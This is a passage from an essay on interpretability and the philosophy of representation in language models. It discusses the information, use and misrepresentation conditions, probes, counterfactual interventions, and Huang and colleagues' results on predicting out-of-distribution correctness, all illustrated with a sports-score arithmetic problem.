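A causal common factor in the scores problem would be a single state for the second-period score that the model uses to answer several questions. Changing that state from 5 to 7 should change the model's answers to 11 for the total, 3 for the difference between the periods and 5.5 for the average. If only the total changes, the model probably works out the score separately for each question.

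### Three conditions for representation

Philosophers usually require more than a causal role for something to count as a representation. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns three widely accepted conditions into tests for language models. Hidden states represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and they could in principle misrepresent it. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition.

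The test for information uses a probe. Its average loss on new examples, a measure of its errors, sets a minimum for the information that the hidden state h carries about a property Z:

information ≥ H(Z) − average loss

H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at the hidden state. If the second-period score is equally likely to be any of 16 numbers, H(Z) is 4 bits. A probe with an average loss of 1 bit then shows that the hidden state carries at least 3 bits of information about the score.

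The second-period score passes this test too easily if the increase is always 25%, so a better test varies the percentage. A first-period score of 4 with an increase of 25% and a first-period score of 2 with an increase of 150% both give a second-period score of 5, so a probe that reads 5 in both cases can't be relying on the first-period score alone. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares information that a model doesn't use to the ripples made when block letters spelling a word are thrown into a pond. The pond doesn't represent the word, even though a good enough instrument might recover it from the ripples.

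To test whether the model uses the second-period score, the researcher removes the information about it, leaves the rest of the hidden state alone, and checks whether the model gets more totals wrong. This is difficult because nobody knows how later layers read the score. Harding proposes removing the information so that no plausible reader can recover it, as judged by a set of successful probes, and suggests restricting the set to linear probes that are as small as possible. The percentages need to vary here too, because otherwise the researcher can't remove the second-period score without also removing the first. If the model gets more totals wrong after the removal, and answers 14 when the score is swapped to 10, the score passes.

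Misrepresentation is meant to explain a model's failures, as use explains its successes. In one of Harding's examples, a model wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. Similarly, if the state for the second-period score is 6 in the original problem and the model answers 10, the obvious explanation is that the model misrepresents the score.

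### What makes a value wrong

That explanation assumes that the state is supposed to stand for the second-period score. Suppose a model solves every problem with an increase of 25% correctly, except when the first-period score is 12. The second-period score should then be 15 and the total 27, but the state takes the value 16 and the model answers 28. Two algorithms could describe this model:

- The simple algorithm adds the increase to the first-period score. It fits every case except this one.
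- The exact algorithm does the same, but adds an extra point if the first-period score is 12. It fits every case.

The 16 is a mistake under the simple algorithm, but under the exact one the variable should be 16, so the state represents it correctly. Someone can always write an exact algorithm by adding the model's errors as exceptions. If the best description is always the closest fit, then no state ever misrepresents anything. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that misrepresentation seems to require a reason to prefer some algorithms to more accurate ones.

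They suggest two such reasons. The larger system might treat 28 as an error and tend to correct it, in which case the simple algorithm describes what the system is moving toward. Or simpler algorithms might generally predict better. Harding sets a standard of correctness by specifying the task in advance, and notes that training, which favours some outputs over others, might be what gives a network its task.

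It is hard to say what that task is for a language model. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that whether a state is wrong should depend on the system's own standard, not an interpreter's. But a language model learns to predict text. If its training text often contained the mistake about 12, answering 28 would be a good prediction even though the arithmetic is wrong. Training that rewards correct answers makes it easier to call the 16 an error.

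*Representation in large language models* (2025) instead argues that a test for representation needn't include the possibility of error, because representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. That avoids the difficulty but gives up an easy way to distinguish a model that tracks the second-period score badly from one that tracks something slightly different.

### Predicting new cases

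Behaviour outside the cases already studied could also justify preferring the simple algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard want explanations to predict behaviour on new inputs and after more training, partly because researchers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and rarely have an exact definition of the task.

Suppose a child succeeds at comparing pairs of shapes with pairs of faces, and a psychologist explains this by saying that the child judges each pair as same or different and then compares the judgements. If that is right, a child who can also tell up from down should succeed with arrows. If the child fails, the internal state for the second pair represented at most sameness of facial expression, not sameness in general. Some philosophers go further and accept claims about representation only if the supposed representation plays a central part in how the system generalises.

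Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. For five tasks where earlier research had proposed a full or partial algorithm, they used distributed alignment search to locate the algorithm's variables. Then they altered the inputs in ten ways that shouldn't matter, such as replacing dollars with lira in questions about prices. They aimed to predict which of the model's answers would be correct.

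The most successful method, counterfactual simulation, swaps the state of a variable from the new problem into several familiar problems that the model solves correctly. If the model then gives the answers the algorithm predicts, the variable is probably working as usual, and the method predicts a correct answer to the new problem. The main alternatives were the model's confidence and a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the last token of the prompt.

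The table shows results for one alteration of each task. A score is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The confidence column uses the best of four ways of calculating confidence.

| Task and alteration | Confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
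| Completing "Ben gave it to", names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Multiple-choice questions, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten alterations and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. On the original price questions, the probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation 0.907. When the currency changed, the probe's score fell by about a third of a point, while counterfactual simulation's fell by only about 0.05. The probe had apparently learned signs of success specific to questions in dollars.

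This is good evidence that locating a variable can reveal something lasting about how a model works. But some states in early layers had high interchange accuracy and still predicted correct answers poorly. In the scores problem, a state for the percentage might likewise pass every swap and still be little help in predicting whether the total will be right. Huang and colleagues think the model computes the early-layer states easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. They suggest that if two candidate states have similar interchange accuracy, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts correct answers.

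The method needs a good algorithm to start from. On the original multiple-choice questions, which cover subjects from law to algebra, it scored slightly lower than confidence, 0.785 against 0.810. These questions share only their format, so the algorithm describes very little of what a model does to answer them. None of the five tasks involves a chain of calculations as long as a competition solution. A comparable test of a reasoning graph would be to use it to predict which step of an unfamiliar problem a model will get wrong.

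These experiments also don't test further learning. Suppose additional training, using only questions about totals, teaches a model that every team gets an extra point in the second period. If the model uses a single state for the second-period score in several answers, its answers about the difference between the periods might change too, much like the revised sentences in Davies's argument. But the model could also learn to add 1 at the end, which would leave its answers about the difference unchanged. As Geiger, Harding and Icard point out, predicting which will happen requires some knowledge of how the network learns.

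### Representing the dependence itself

These tests all concern the value of the second-period score, so a model could pass them without representing the graph, just as the wired calculator could. It might compute 4+1 and then 4+5 without having a separate state for the dependence of the total on the second-period score, just as Evans's rule for combining words has no state of its own.

To look for information about the dependence, a researcher needs problems in which the dependence changes but the numbers don't. In the original problem, the total is 4+5=9. In a second version, the team scores the same points, but officials cancel those from the second period and award a bonus of 5. The total is still 4+5=9, but it no longer depends on the second-period score. Since every value is the same in both versions, a state that distinguishes them must carry information other than the values.

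It might carry only the word "bonus". The researcher should therefore vary the wording and include problems that mention a bonus that doesn't count. The next step is to swap the state from the second version into a run on the original problem, without changing the text. If the state represents the dependence, the swap should affect several tasks:

- After a correction of the second-period score to 7, the model should keep the total at 9 instead of changing it to 11.
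- When somebody asks which lines need redoing after that correction, the model should leave out the total.
- When somebody asks whether a better second period would have raised the total, the model should answer no.

Changing the value of the second-period score, by contrast, should alter the total but not the model's answers about which quantities matter.

The state should also be able to go wrong. If a confusing mention of a bonus makes it wrong, the model should make matching mistakes in all three tasks, just as a speaker who loses the state for "ba" stops understanding three sentences at once. Unrelated mistakes would suggest that the model works out the dependence from the text each time. A state that guides all three tasks still falls far short of a belief in Evans's sense, but it has more uses than the rat's aversion or a calculator's wiring, which affects only the totals.

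Current evidence for represented graphs doesn't meet this standard. Zhong and colleagues trained probes on proofs to test for information about the graph and ran a steering experiment to test whether the model uses it, but only on a single task.

### If usefulness is enough

On a deflationary view, people are justified in saying that a model has or represents a structure if that description helps them explain, predict or control what the model does, and there is no further fact about whether it really does. Harding moves toward this view by noting that even if the states of language models had no meaning apart from human interpretation, researchers would still need to say why explanations in terms of representation are useful. Wright similarly suggests that scientists can devise a program that would guide a pigeon home, then ask whether homing pigeons embody it, without supposing that the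 birds know anything the program contains.

This view explains why people readily say that a calculator stores a number, and it lets researchers proceed before philosophers agree about representation. It also solves the problem of the 16, because the simple algorithm is easier to use and almost always right. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise hold that claims about representation depend on what people want explained, though their definition of implementation does not depend on this.

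But usefulness for prediction is too weak a standard on its own. In the instruction-following task with longer prompts, the model's confidence predicted correct answers better than the causal variables did, yet a confidence score isn't the structure of the model's reasoning. A description justifies talk of structure only if it predicts something a simpler description can't, such as the result of changing one step while holding the others fixed. Even on the deflationary view, the arrows in a *KisMATH* graph need to predict more than the rule that numbers matter in arithmetic does.
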